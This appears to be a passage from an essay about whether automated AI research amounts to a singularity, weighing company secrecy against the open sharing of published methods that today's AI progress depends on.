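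The argument that AI has started a singularity differs from the claim that one is already here because it relies on AI, rather than people, to do the research. A company could copy an automated researcher but not a human contributor, so runaway progress is more plausible.

It also differs in how widely people share the results. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Open-source developers publish in order to speed up other developers. The most advanced work on automated AI research now takes place inside a few companies, each with a reason to keep its best methods from the others.

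Yet these companies depend heavily on shared work. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and anyone could build on it. Most of the stronger submissions in TasteVal combined published components. GPT-6 Astra's score on Epoch AI's test came largely from a published method. The Navier–Stokes proof built on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in recent years. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran their experiments partly on models that other companies had released for anyone to download.

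A defender of the already-here claim could therefore call AI the latest and most powerful product of the open-source loop, which is partly true historically. Nobody knows how much later today's models would have come if researchers had kept their methods secret, but the damage to science when communication broke down in the First World War suggests that the delay might have been long. Still, sharing the materials that AI needs to improve itself is different from AI improving itself. If AI begins to design its own successors, the singularity in Good's sense will date from then rather than from the first shared repository.

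It is uncertain how long AI will keep depending on research that people publish. As long as models mostly recombine published work, a company that wants better AI benefits when other researchers publish, even if it keeps its own results secret. If a model regularly invented new methods, the company would benefit less from others' publications, since it could produce new ideas itself and keep them secret.
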